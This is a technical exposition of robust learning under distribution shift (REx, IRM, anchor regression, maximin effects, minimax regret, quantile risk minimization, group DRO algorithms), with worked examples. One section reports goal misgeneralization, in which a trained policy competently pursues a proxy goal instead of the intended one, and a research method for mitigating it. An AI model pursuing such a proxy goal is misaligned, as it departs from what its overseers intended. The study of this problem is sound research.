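With β = 10 and β = 20, the minimax version of REx achieves nothing beyond group DRO. Its objective is never below the training maximum when λ_min is zero or negative, and 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 already has equal risks. V-REx approaches the same predictor as λ grows. The reason is visible in the risk, written as a function of β:

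R_β(f) = 2b²β² − 2b(2 − a)β + (1 − a)² + 1 + b².

When b is not zero, the risk is a parabola in β, so it can be equal at two values of β but not at three. A predictor that uses X2 can therefore have equal risks in two environments, but it can have equal risks in three environments with different values of β only if b = 0, which means it does not use X2. Among the predictors with b = 0, f = X1 has the lowest risk.

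Adding β = 15 as a third training environment changes the limit of V-REx from 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 to X1. It has no effect on group DRO, because β = 15 is not the hardest environment. The table compares three predictors for these training environments.

| Predictor | Risk at β = 10 | β = 15 | β = 20 | β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 (group DRO) | 0.204 | 0.024 | 0.204 | 332 |
| 1.22X1 + 0.026X2 | 0.779 | 0.745 | 0.779 | 63 |
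| X1 (limit of V-REx) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three risks in the middle row are nearly equal, with a variance of only 0.00025, and they sum to 2.30, compared with 3 for f = X1. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for this predictor than for f = X1 unless λ is above about 2,750. With real data, it would also take roughly 8,000 examples from each environment for the difference between 0.745 and 0.779 to reach two standard errors. Three environments are enough in principle, but the differences that matter can be very small when the environments are alike.

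Equal risks are also the wrong goal if some environments are noisier than others. Suppose N has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another. Then f = X1 has risks of 1 and 4, and a strong penalty would rule it out, although it uses the only stable relation. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish noise from a poor fit and may make equally bad predictions in every environment.

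### Interventions and causal coefficients

In the linear example, a change in β can be read as an intervention on the step from Y to X2. One can then define the target family as all distributions that such interventions could produce, without reference to distance.

Take a linear model in which

X = A + V and Y = w*·X + U.

The vector w* contains the causal coefficients. V and U are noise terms that may be correlated, for example because of a hidden common cause, and A is an independent shift whose distribution changes between environments. The error of a predictor w·X is (w* − w)·(A + V) + U. If A can be arbitrarily large in every direction, the worst-case risk is infinite unless w = w*, in which case it is the variance of U. Bühlmann states more generally that the causal coefficients minimize the worst-case risk over arbitrarily strong interventions. The equation for Y must stay the same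 in every environment, which rules out interventions that act directly on Y or on a hidden cause. The interventions must also reach every input.

If the shifts are bounded, the causal coefficients are usually not the best choice. Let X be a single number, with w* = 1, variances of 1 for V and U and a covariance of 0.5 between them. Suppose that the mean square of A is at most M. The worst-case risk is then

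(w − 1)²(1 + M) − (w − 1) + 1,

which is smallest at w = 1 + 0.5/(1 + M). The correlation between V and U makes X a better predictor of Y than its causal effect alone would suggest, and it pays to use some of that correlation as long as M is finite.

*Anchor regression* (2018) is based on this idea. Its worst-case formula appeared earlier as a penalty on the part of the error that the environment predicts. The bound M is γ times the mean square of the shifts in the training data, and γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. If A is 1 in one training environment and −1 in another, least squares gives w = 1.25. For γ = 4, the best coefficient is 1.10, with a worst-case risk of 0.95, compared with 1.06 for least squares and a risk of 1 for the causal coefficient. For γ = 100, the best coefficient is 1.005, almost equal to the causal coefficient.

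### Searching for invariance

If the causal inputs are unknown, one can look for a set of inputs that predicts Y the same way in every training environment. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* tests subsets of the inputs for this property, but d inputs have 2^d subsets. Arjovsky also objects that subsets of pixels make little sense for images, since a cow can appear anywhere in the image. IRM avoids both problems by learning its representation Φ(X) from all the inputs together.

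Arjovsky proves a bound on the worst-case risk over the whole target family when a representation Φ(X) is approximately invariant. Suppose that the distribution of Y given Φ(X) differs by at most δ in total variation between any two environments in the family, that the loss never exceeds C, and that the expected loss in one environment is at most κ for every value of Φ(X). Then the worst-case risk is at most κ + Cδ. With κ = 0.1, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is at most 0.15. The training data can show that a representation is invariant in the training environments, but the theorem requires approximate invariance across the whole family.

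In the linear example, this difference is a real obstacle. Take Φ(X) = aX1 + bX2, followed by a single multiplier. The multiplier 1 is optimal at β if the prediction is uncorrelated with its own error, which means that

2b²β² − 2b(1 − a)β + a² − a + b² = 0.

The predictor f = X1 satisfies this for every β. But for b other than zero, the equation is again a quadratic in β with up to two solutions, and −0.796X1 + 0.060X2 satisfies it at both β = 10 and β = 20. Its training risks are 1.60 and 0.40, so its average is exactly 1, the same as that of f = X1. IRM therefore ranks the two predictors equally, although at β = −200 the risk of f = X1 is about 1 and that of the other is about 358. A third training environment removes the problem, as it did for REx.

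*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, discussed earlier for its result on linear models, also considers nonlinear models. It shows that a nonlinear predictor can satisfy the IRM condition almost perfectly on the training data and still behave like the ERM solution on test data that are not sufficiently similar to the training data, which is the case IRM was designed to handle.

IRM also does not help when only the distribution of the inputs changes. Krueger and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses all the inputs is then already invariant, so IRM's invariance condition excludes nothing. When the model has limited flexibility, REx can still improve on ERM by giving more weight to inputs that are rare in the pooled data. IRM works better than REx when the environments differ in noise.

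### A family set by second moments

Anchor regression assumes that shifts add to the inputs. This assumption fails in the linear example, where β multiplies Y. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) assumes nothing about how the data arise and requires only finite second moments, such as variances and covariances. Its method takes the difference between the risks in two training environments as a function of the predictor's coefficients w. The penalty R_Δ⁺(w) is centred on the stationary point of this difference and grows with the squared distance from it, fastest in directions where the environments differ most.

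The family contains every distribution whose matrix of second moments is at most the average training matrix plus γ/2 times the matrix of the penalty. ("At most" means that no linear combination of the inputs and the outcome has a larger mean square than the bound allows.) For every linear predictor, the worst-case risk over this family is exactly

[R_1(w) + R_2(w)]/2 + (γ/2)R_Δ⁺(w).

With γ = 0 the solution is pooled least squares, and as γ grows it approaches the stationary point.

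For β = 10 and β = 20, the difference between the risks is 600b² − 20b(2 − a). Its stationary point is b = 0 and a = 2, so the method discards X2 but predicts Y with 2X1, which has a risk of 2 for every β. The error of 2X1 is N − X1, which is uncorrelated with Y and therefore with X2 for every β. Once γ is large enough, the family contains the distribution for any given β, but it also contains distributions that no β produces, such as ones where a disturbance to X1 changes Y by twice the size of the disturbance. Over this family, the worst-case risk of f = X1 is about 1 + γ/6.

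The theorem is correct, and 2X1 is the right answer for large γ if all those distributions are possible. To interpret the limit as a causal coefficient, Berarducci and colleagues need further conditions. One is that the average product of each input with the causal error is the same in both environments. Here the causal error is N, and its average product with X2 is β, which differs between the environments, so the condition fails.

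### When the data leave the worst case undetermined

Even a precise description of the family may leave the worst-case risk unknown if the description depends on quantities that the training data do not determine. In the linear example, X1 has the same standard normal distribution in both training environments, so the data are equally compatible with X1 causing Y and with a hidden cause affecting both. This ambiguity does not matter if only β can change, but it does if future interventions may also shift X1. A shift with mean square s leaves the risk of f = X1 at 1 if X1 causes Y with coefficient 1, but raises it to 1 + s if the association comes entirely from a hidden cause.

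Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, propose taking a second maximum, over all the models that fit the training data. They work with the linear model X = A + V described above and need an upper bound C on the length of w*, because otherwise the result can be infinite. For shifts in directions that never occurred in training, their formula adds the term

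s(C′ + ‖w′‖)²

to the risk from familiar sources. Here s is the permitted size of the new shifts, C′ is the largest possible length of the part of w* that the data leave undetermined, and w′ is the part of the predictor that relies on the new directions. The two lengths add up because, in the worst case, the true coefficients point the opposite way from the predictor's.

Applied to X1 alone (leaving X2 aside because β can take any value), with C = 1, the worst-case risk of the predictor aX1 is

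s(1 + |a|)² + (1 − a)² + 1.

The best coefficient is (1 − s)/(1 + s) for s below 1 and zero for s of 1 or more. With s = 0.25 it is 0.6, and the worst-case risk is 1.8. At s = 1 the best predictor ignores X1 and has a worst-case risk of 3, compared with 5 for f = X1. Kostin and colleagues show that, in general, the optimal predictor uses most of the available information when the new shifts are small and does not use the new directions when the shifts are large. No predictor can remove the sC′² term from the risk, so the best achievable worst-case risk keeps growing with s. It levels off if all future shifts lie in directions seen in training.

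Anchor regression is close to optimal when new shifts are tiny, but when they are large it can be far from optimal and may do little better than least squares. Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In each of 28 problems, they predicted the activity of one gene from three others, training on undisturbed cells and cells in which one of the three had been switched off. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test cells had the same gene switched off. As the share of test cells with a different gene switched off grew, existing methods fell further behind the predictor that allows for undetermined coefficients.

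The bound C is an assumption that we cannot check with the data, yet raising it from 1 to 2 raises the smallest worst-case risk at s = 1 from 3 to 6. A suitable training environment helps more than a careful choice of C. In a second version of the linear example, Arjovsky lets the mean of X1 be 1 in the environment β = 10 and 2 in the environment β = 20. If the shift affects Y only through X1, the change in the mean of Y equals the causal coefficient, so the two environments determine it.

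## Loss, regret or a quantile

Even for a fixed family of environments, the worst case depends on what one measures in each environment. Maximum risk measures the whole loss, including the part that no predictor could avoid. If one hospital's images are so blurred that even the best possible program often misreads them, that hospital can determine the maximum.

Worst-case risk across environments has three common alternatives. The first subtracts the lowest attainable risk in each environment, which gives the regret. The second subtracts the risk of a fixed reference prediction instead. The third keeps the risk and replaces the maximum over environments with a quantile.

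### Two environments with different noise

A small example shows how the answers differ. Y has mean 0 and variance 1 in environment A, and mean 1 and variance 10 in environment B. There are no inputs, so a predictor is a single number c. Its mean squared error is the variance of Y plus the squared distance from c to the mean:

R_A(c) = c² + 1 and R_B(c) = (c − 1)² + 10.

For every c below 5, R_B is larger than R_A. Minimizing the maximum therefore means minimizing R_B, which gives c = 1, and environment A has no influence. If the variance in B were 1, the answer would be 0.5. As that variance rises from 0 to 2, the answer moves from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for any larger variance, although the two means do not change.

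The lowest attainable risks are 1 in A and 10 in B, so the regrets are c² in A and (c − 1)² in B. The larger regret is smallest at c = 0.5, where the two are equal.

For the last criterion, take 0 as the reference prediction. Its risk is the mean of Y², which is 1 in A and 11 in B. The explained variance is the amount by which c reduces this risk:

V_A(c) = 1 − (c² + 1) = −c² and V_B(c) = 11 − (c − 1)² − 10 = 2c − c².

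Both explained variances are zero at c = 0, and any other c makes V_A negative, so maximizing the smaller of the two gives c = 0.

| Criterion | c | Risk in A, B | Regret in A, B | Explained variance in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum risk | 1 | 2, 10 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.5 | 1.25, 10.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| Largest minimum explained variance | 0 | 1, 11 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

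Predicting c = 1 limits the loss itself. An insurer that must hold enough money to pay for every error has good reason to choose it, because unavoidable losses cost as much as avoidable ones. Predicting 0.5 limits how much worse the user does than someone who knew the environment. Predicting 0 ensures that the loss is no higher than the reference's in any environment, which suits a hospital that wants to replace a working method without harming anyone.

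ERM also gives 0.5 if A and B supply equal amounts of data. If A supplies 99 observations for each one from B, ERM gives 0.01, but the minimax regret solution is still 0.5.

In the earlier linear example, f = X1 minimizes the worst-case risk for any family that contains β = 0, but it does not always minimize the maximum regret. If the family contains only β = 0 and β = 20, f = X1 has a regret of almost 1 at β = 20, where the best linear predictor has a risk of 1/401. The smallest maximum regret is 0.171, which 0.588X1 + 0.035X2 attains. This predictor has a risk of 1.171 at β = 0 and 0.174 at β = 20, whereas f = X1 has a risk of 1 at both. If β can be any real number, f = X1 is the best linear predictor under both criteria, because any predictor that uses X2 has unbounded risk.

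### Maximin effects

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, studied the explained-variance criterion for linear regression. In their model, each environment e has its own coefficient vector θ_e, with Y = θ_e·X plus noise, and the inputs have the same distribution in every environment. They call the predictor that maximizes the minimum explained variance across environments the maximin effect.

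It has a simple geometry. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, a predictor w·X has explained variance

V_e(w) = 2w·θ_e − ‖w‖².

The noise variance has cancelled. Let θ* be the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the vectors θ_e. The whole hull lies on the far side of the plane through θ* at right angles to the line from the origin, so θ*·θ_e is at least ‖θ*‖² for every e. The choice w = θ* therefore explains at least ‖θ*‖² in every environment. No other w can guarantee as much. Since θ* is a weighted average of the θ_e, the smallest V_e(w) is at most the same weighted average of the explained variances, which is

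2w·θ* − ‖w‖² = ‖θ*‖² − ‖w − θ*‖².

The maximin effect is thus θ*. For correlated inputs the result is the same, except that the variance of the predictions replaces squared length.

In an example from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, the coefficients are (1, η), with η uniform between −4 and 6. Pooled least squares gives (1, 1), which explains a variance of 2η, averaging 2 but ranging from −8 to 12. The maximin effect is (1, 0), which explains a variance of 1 for every η.

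If the hull contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero, and no linear predictor can improve on the reference in every environment. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat this as a warning that ordinary regression may mislead. They also say that coefficients that can take either sign are set to zero, and *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) interprets a nonzero maximin effect as evidence that an input's influence has the same direction everywhere. In general, only the converse is true, that a coefficient with the same sign everywhere stays nonzero, because θ* is a weighted average of the environments' coefficient vectors. For example, if those vectors are (1, 2) and (2, −0.5), the point in their hull closest to the origin is about (1.55, 0.62), and its second coefficient is positive although that coefficient has opposite signs in the two environments.

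Adding an environment can only enlarge the hull, so it moves the maximin effect closer to the origin or leaves its length unchanged. The minimax regret solution can move farther away. Adding an environment with η = 100 to the example changes that solution's second coefficient from 1 to 48, while the maximin effect remains (1, 0). A mistaken environment can still shrink the maximin effect, however. A single one with coefficients (−1, 0) would bring the origin into the hull and reduce the effect to zero.

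The solution also depends on the reference prediction. In the example with A and B, the hull is the interval from 0 to 1, and the solution is the point in it closest to the reference. A reference of 3 would give c = 1 instead of 0. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that any reference inside the hull is its own solution, so using the pooled estimate as the reference would return the pooled estimate.

They applied the method to predicting the next minute's change in the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of twelve financial series. They split the training data, more than half a million observations, into three consecutive blocks. Least squares did very well early in the training period, then weakened, and was much worse on later data. The maximin estimate performed more evenly across the training period and about as well on later data. The example uses one exchange rate and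 a rather arbitrary choice of blocks, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

*Magging* (2014) gives a fast way to compute maximin effects from large data sets by fitting each group separately and combining the estimates. The method requires the inputs to have the same distribution in every group. Freni and colleagues prove that when the distributions differ, the predictor with the smallest maximum risk need not be a weighted average of the separate fits. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* allows for such differences by defining the effect for a particular target distribution of the inputs, so the effect depends on the target.

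### Minimax regret and its guarantee

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, apply regret to general predictors and losses. Their family contains reweighted versions of a training distribution P₀, and their method, MRO, looks for

min_f max_P [R_P(f) − min_g R_P(g)],

where f and g range over the same set of predictors.

They illustrate the difference from DRO with an outcome that is 1 with probability μ and otherwise 0, where μ can be anything from 1/2 to 1. With squared error, DRO predicts 1/2, which has a risk of 1/4 for every μ, even μ = 1, where predicting 1 would have no error. MRO predicts 3/4, which reduces the largest regret from 1/4 to 1/16 but raises the largest risk from 1/4 to 5/16.

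Their main theorem concerns the predictor that minimizes the largest regret measured on n training examples. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, does not change too abruptly with the prediction, and no distribution in the family gives any example more than B times its weight under P₀, then with high probability the fitted predictor's regret under every P is at most

(smallest possible maximum regret) + O(B/√n).

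The second term also grows with the richness of the set of predictors and with the logarithm of the number of distributions. The theorem is useful only if some predictor has low regret everywhere. For squared error and a convex set of predictors, the extra term improves to order B/n. Agarwal and Zhang prove that DRO's worst-case risk cannot in general converge that fast, even with two distributions. Noise in Y makes estimates of raw risk fluctuate, and much of that fluctuation cancels when one subtracts another predictor's risk on the same data. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) extends its worst-case guarantees to regret for families of input transformations, such as rotations of an image.

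Freni and colleagues prove the corresponding result for groups, mentioned earlier, that the largest regret over all mixtures of the training environments equals the largest regret in training. For a mixture with weights λ_e,

Σ λ_e R_e(f) − min_g Σ λ_e R_e(g) ≤ Σ λ_e [R_e(f) − min_g R_e(g)],

because a single g that must serve the whole mixture cannot do better than a separate g for each environment. The right-hand side is an average of regrets, so it never exceeds the largest one. In the half-and-half mixture of A and B, for instance, c = 0.5 has no regret at all.

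If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee also covers any environment whose average outcome given X is a weighted average of those in training. Unlike the earlier bound on the mean squared error, it holds there at any noise level, provided that the set of predictors contains all these averages, and it also holds for explained variance. In a new environment with mean 0.5 and variance 100, the prediction 0.5 has zero regret but a risk of 100, far above its training maximum of 10.25. A bound on regret does not limit this loss to the user.

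### The price of knowing the best attainable risk

Computing regret requires the lowest risk that any allowed predictor could reach in each environment. For A and B this means estimating both means, and the solution is the midpoint of the two estimates. With 20 observations from B, the standard error of its mean is 0.71, so the midpoint has a standard error of at least 0.35. Regret removes noise from the objective, but this estimation can reintroduce it. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm has to fit a separate predictor for every distribution in the family, so it is practical only for families of modest size. To match the statistical error, they suggest n² rounds of refitting for n examples, or a million rounds for 1,000 examples.

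Regret also depends on the set of predictors, as a second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows (with 0.01 in place of their small number ε).

| Predictor | Risk under P₁ | Risk under P₂ | Maximum risk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

MRO chooses f₂ and DRO chooses f₃. Agarwal and Zhang consider f₃ arguably the right choice, since it is far better than f₂ under P₂ and only slightly worse under P₁. MRO's choice between the two depends on f₁, which neither method would select. If f₁ is removed, the lowest risk under P₁ becomes 0.5, the maximum regret of f₃ falls to 0.01, and MRO also chooses f₃.

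A different problem arises when the set of allowed predictors is too limited. If every one of them misclassifies at least 40 percent of one hospital's images, a predictor that misclassifies 40 percent has zero regret there, whether the errors come from blurred images or a poor choice of model.

### Regret and goal misgeneralization

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial which actions bring reward. Its rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, is its return. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, one that led to the same behavior as the intended goal in most of training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is usually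 in the top left corner, so that going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese. The two goals lead to different behavior only in the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which the paper calls distinguishing levels.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most ε on average, so training that comes within ε of the highest average return may produce such a policy. Minimizing the maximum regret rules this out. A policy that can observe which level it is in can act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and hence under every distribution of levels.

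Maximizing the lowest return would not give this protection, because it runs into the same problem as the blurred hospital example. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in one maze, every policy has a return of zero there, so the lowest return is zero whatever the policy does in the other mazes.

The guarantee weakens when the policy cannot tell which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the possible loss then grows by the difference between the smallest maximum regret over all levels and the smallest regret under the deployment distribution. The example with A and B has the same gap. A user who only ever meets A could have no regret by predicting 0, but has a regret of 0.25 under the minimax regret solution.

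The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In most training runs, distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 percent of the levels. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. The alternative methods estimate the current policy's regret on many levels and train more often on those where it is high. In the game with the corner, all of these methods learned the intended goal with 1 percent distinguishing levels. The most flexible method also creates new levels by altering existing ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it learned the intended goal in all three games even with 0.001 percent distinguishing levels.

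Without that information, the same method used the highest return reached so far on a level as its estimate of the best attainable return. This version did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. High returns rarely occur by chance on that game's distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret was misleading. The approach also assumes that training can include distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them.

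### A quantile over random environments

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object to the maximum for another reason, which is that the worst environment may be very unlikely. They assume that environments are random draws from some distribution, so that a predictor's risk is itself a random quantity. Their criterion is the q-quantile of that risk, the smallest t for which

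Pr[R_e(f) ≤ t] ≥ q.

With q = 0.9, the predictor's risk is at most t in 90 percent of environments. With q = 1, the criterion is the worst case, excluding environments of probability zero. Unlike the prior-weighted average, the quantile does not depend on how far the risk exceeds t in the remaining environments.

Suppose B occurs with probability 5 percent and A otherwise. For q = 0.9, the quantile is the risk in A and the best prediction is 0. For any q above 0.95, the quantile is the maximum risk and the best prediction is 1. So a quantile removes the influence of a noisy environment only if that environment is rare enough.

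In practice, only the risks in m training environments are available, and a quantile of these can never exceed the largest of them. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth the observed risks with kernel density estimation. They replace each risk R_i with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, average these distributions, and choose the predictor for which the q-quantile of the result is lowest. This quantile is the t that solves

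(1/m) Σ Φ((t − R_i)/h) = q,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each small distribution. For risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a common rule gives h = 0.085. The 0.95-quantile is then 0.39 and the 0.99-quantile is 0.46, both above any risk in the data. How far the tail reaches depends on the rule for h, which is an assumption about environments that nobody has seen.

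A simpler version fits one normal distribution to all the risks. Its q-quantile is their mean plus z standard deviations, where z is 1.64 for q = 0.95. As q approaches one, z grows without limit, so the spread of the risks dominates the objective. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the solution then approaches the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal in all training environments. They prove the same for the smoothed version under suitable bandwidth rules. In the linear example, this limit is 0.204X1 + 0.060X2 for training environments β = 10 and 20, and X1 once β = 15 is added, as for V-REx. They also give conditions under which the limit recovers the causal coefficients of a linear model, including that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment.

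When noise levels differ, that condition fails, and the result can be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. The risks in A and B are equal only at c = 5, where both are 26. Even at q = 0.95, the version with a single normal distribution predicts 1.66, which is outside the range of the two means and has higher risk than c = 1 in both environments.

The main test on real data was to recognize 182 animal species in iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic cameras. Each camera is an environment, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the mean and three quantiles of the risk over the test cameras.

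| Method | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, q = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, q = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

High values of q reduced the risk on difficult cameras and also reduced the mean risk, which is ERM's objective. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras were harder than randomly drawn ones would be. Training with a given q did not always give the lowest risk at that quantile. Training with q = 0.9 gave a lower median than training with q = 0.5, and q = 0.25 gave a mean of 2.03, the worst of all the methods.

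On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecule dataset with 43,793 test environments, q = 0.99 lowered the worst risk from 16.04 for ERM to 7.16 and raised the mean risk only from 0.051 to 0.053. These environments contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst risk is weak evidence about a whole population. The quantiles printed for group DRO and IRM are the same as those for iWildCam, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used to compare q = 0.99 with those methods.

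In ColoredMNIST, the color of a digit predicts its label in training but is misleading at test time. Starting from a network trained with ERM, the quantile method reached 71.4 percent test accuracy, compared with 71.6 for V-REx, 29.0 for group DRO and 27.9 for ERM. From a random initialization, it reached only 53.4 percent.

Interpreting q as a probability requires the training and test environments to be independent draws from the same source, the assumption that the worst-case criterion was meant to avoid. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and propose making it closer to true by choosing, say, 100 hospitals at random before collecting data. How many hospitals are sampled also matters, because for a predictor fixed in advance, the largest risk among k random hospitals reaches the 0.95-quantile with probability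 at least 1 − 0.95^k. This bound is below 10 percent for two hospitals and first exceeds 95 percent at 59.

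## Why the worst case is hard to optimize

Minimizing a maximum is harder than ERM. An average of smooth risks is smooth, and a randomly chosen training example gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. A maximum generally has neither property. If the loss is convex, algorithms can still get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible maximum training risk, with good bounds on the number of steps and amount of data they need. Other losses have no such guarantee. Even with a convex loss, estimates of the largest risk are still noisy, and there is still no data from new environments.

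### Kinks in the maximum

Without noise, Y is always 0 in the earlier environment A and always 1 in B. A constant prediction c has risk c² in A and (c − 1)² in B. The larger of the two, max(c², (c − 1)²), is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Its graph has a kink there because the worst environment changes from B to A as c increases. The slope is close to −1 just below 0.5 and close to +1 just above it, so an optimizer cannot tell from the slope that the minimum is near.

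An obvious method is to take gradient steps on whichever environment is currently worst. Starting from c = 0 with a step size of 0.1, B is worst and the slope is −2, so c moves to 0.2. The next values are 0.36, 0.488 and 0.590. Now A is worst, and the next step takes c back to 0.472. c eventually alternates between 4/9 and 5/9, where the largest risk is 0.309. Gradient steps on the average risk with the same step size reduce the distance between c and 0.5 by a fifth each time.

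With a step size of η, the two final values lie η/(2 − 2η) on either side of 0.5. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but slow the approach to 0.5. Algorithms usually shrink the steps gradually or return the average of the values they have visited, which here is 0.5.

Danskin's theorem gives the slope of a maximum in general. Let

F(θ) = max of φ(θ, q) over q in Q,

where θ stands for the predictor's parameters, Q is closed and bounded, and φ and its gradient in θ are continuous in θ and q. The slope of F in a direction d is then

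F′(θ; d) = max of d · ∇_θ φ(θ, q) over all q that attain the maximum at θ.

If only one q attains the maximum, F is differentiable at θ, and its gradient is the gradient of φ with q held fixed. Computing the gradient therefore doesn't require knowing how the adversary's choice would change with θ.

At c = 0.5, the two environments have the same risk, with gradients 1 and −1. The largest risk changes at a rate of max(1, −1) = 1 as c increases and max(−1, 1) = 1 as c decreases, so it rises either way. At this minimum, the two gradients average to zero, although neither is zero itself.

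The theorem requires the exact maximum, though not a convex loss. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) describes what this involves for a ball around a training set of N examples. Each step computes all N losses, finds the worst allowed weights and follows the weighted average of the N gradients. For convex losses, getting within ε of the optimum takes on the order of N/ε² gradient evaluations, compared with 1/ε² for ERM. With a million examples and ε = 0.01, that is ten billion evaluations instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants.

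### The group DRO algorithm

For m training environments, allowing mixtures does not change the maximum, so one can write the problem as a game:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_e R_e(θ),

where the weights q_e are nonnegative and sum to one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that updates the weights and the predictor in turn. With exact risks, one round consists of

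q_e ← q_e exp(η_q R_e(θ)), divided by the sum of these values over all environments,

θ ← θ − η_θ Σ q_e ∇R_e(θ).

In practice, the algorithm repeatedly picks a group at random, draws one example or a small batch from it, and uses the loss on that sample in place of the group's exact risk.

For A and B, the updates start from c = 0 with equal weights, η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1. The risks are 0 and 1, so the first update multiplies the weights by 1 and e ≈ 2.718, then normalizes them to 0.269 and 0.731. The weighted gradient is 0.269 × 0 + 0.731 × (−2) = −1.462, so c moves to 0.146. The table shows this round and some later ones.

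| Round | Risks in A, B before the round | New weights | New c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.021, 0.729 | 0.153, 0.847 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.166, 0.351 | 0.090, 0.910 | 0.508 |
| 9 | 0.512, 0.081 | 0.267, 0.733 | 0.719 |

By the fourth round, c has reached its best value, but it overshoots because B still has a weight of 0.91 from its earlier losses. After the ninth round, c turns back, and its swings shrink until it settles at 0.5, with equal weights on A and B. With the same step size for c, the method that always followed the worst environment never settled. An earlier group DRO algorithm also picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They consider changing the weights gradually important for both stability and their convergence proof.

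Convergence depends on the curvature of the squared error. With the absolute error, the risks are c and 1 − c for c between 0 and 1, and the same updates keep c circling around 0.5. The average of c over the updates still approaches 0.5, which is why convergence guarantees usually apply to the average.

### Convergence for convex losses

The proofs treat the updates as a repeated game between two players. A player's cumulative regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best fixed choice, picked in hindsight, would have improved the player's total. (Unlike the regret defined earlier, it compares choices over time and not within one environment.) Let A_θ and A_q be the cumulative regrets divided by T, θ̄ the average of the parameters θ_t, and φ(θ, q) the weighted risk. Then

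max over q of φ(θ̄, q)

≤ max over q of the average of φ(θ_t, q)

≤ average of φ(θ_t, q_t) + A_q

≤ min over θ of the average of φ(θ, q_t) + A_q + A_θ

≤ min over θ of max over q of φ(θ, q) + A_q + A_θ.

The first inequality requires a convex loss, for which the risk of an average is at most the average of the risks. The next two follow from the definition of cumulative regret, and the last holds because no weights can give more than the maximum. For standard update rules, cumulative regret grows like √T, so the excess worst-case risk of θ̄ falls like 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

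The bound that Sagawa and colleagues prove also grows with the number of groups m, in proportion to m√(log m / T) when the range of the loss dominates. Their algorithm draws groups with equal probability, so it must multiply each gradient by m times the group's weight to keep the estimate unbiased. If one group has nearly all the weight, most draws contribute almost nothing and the rest produce steps up to m times as large as the unscaled gradient would.

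In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) draw each group with a probability equal to its current weight, so the predictor's gradient needs no multiplier. To update the weights, they divide the observed loss by the probability of drawing that group, a technique from the bandit problem, in which a gambler sees only the payoff of the slot machine he chose. They also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

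Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, argue that Soma and colleagues do not properly handle one dependence in that analysis. The losses that determine the weights depend on the predictor, which depends on earlier random draws of groups. Zhang, Bai and colleagues give two methods, one that draws an example from every group in each round and another that draws a single example and uses a bandit algorithm designed for such dependence. Both reach nearly the same rate.

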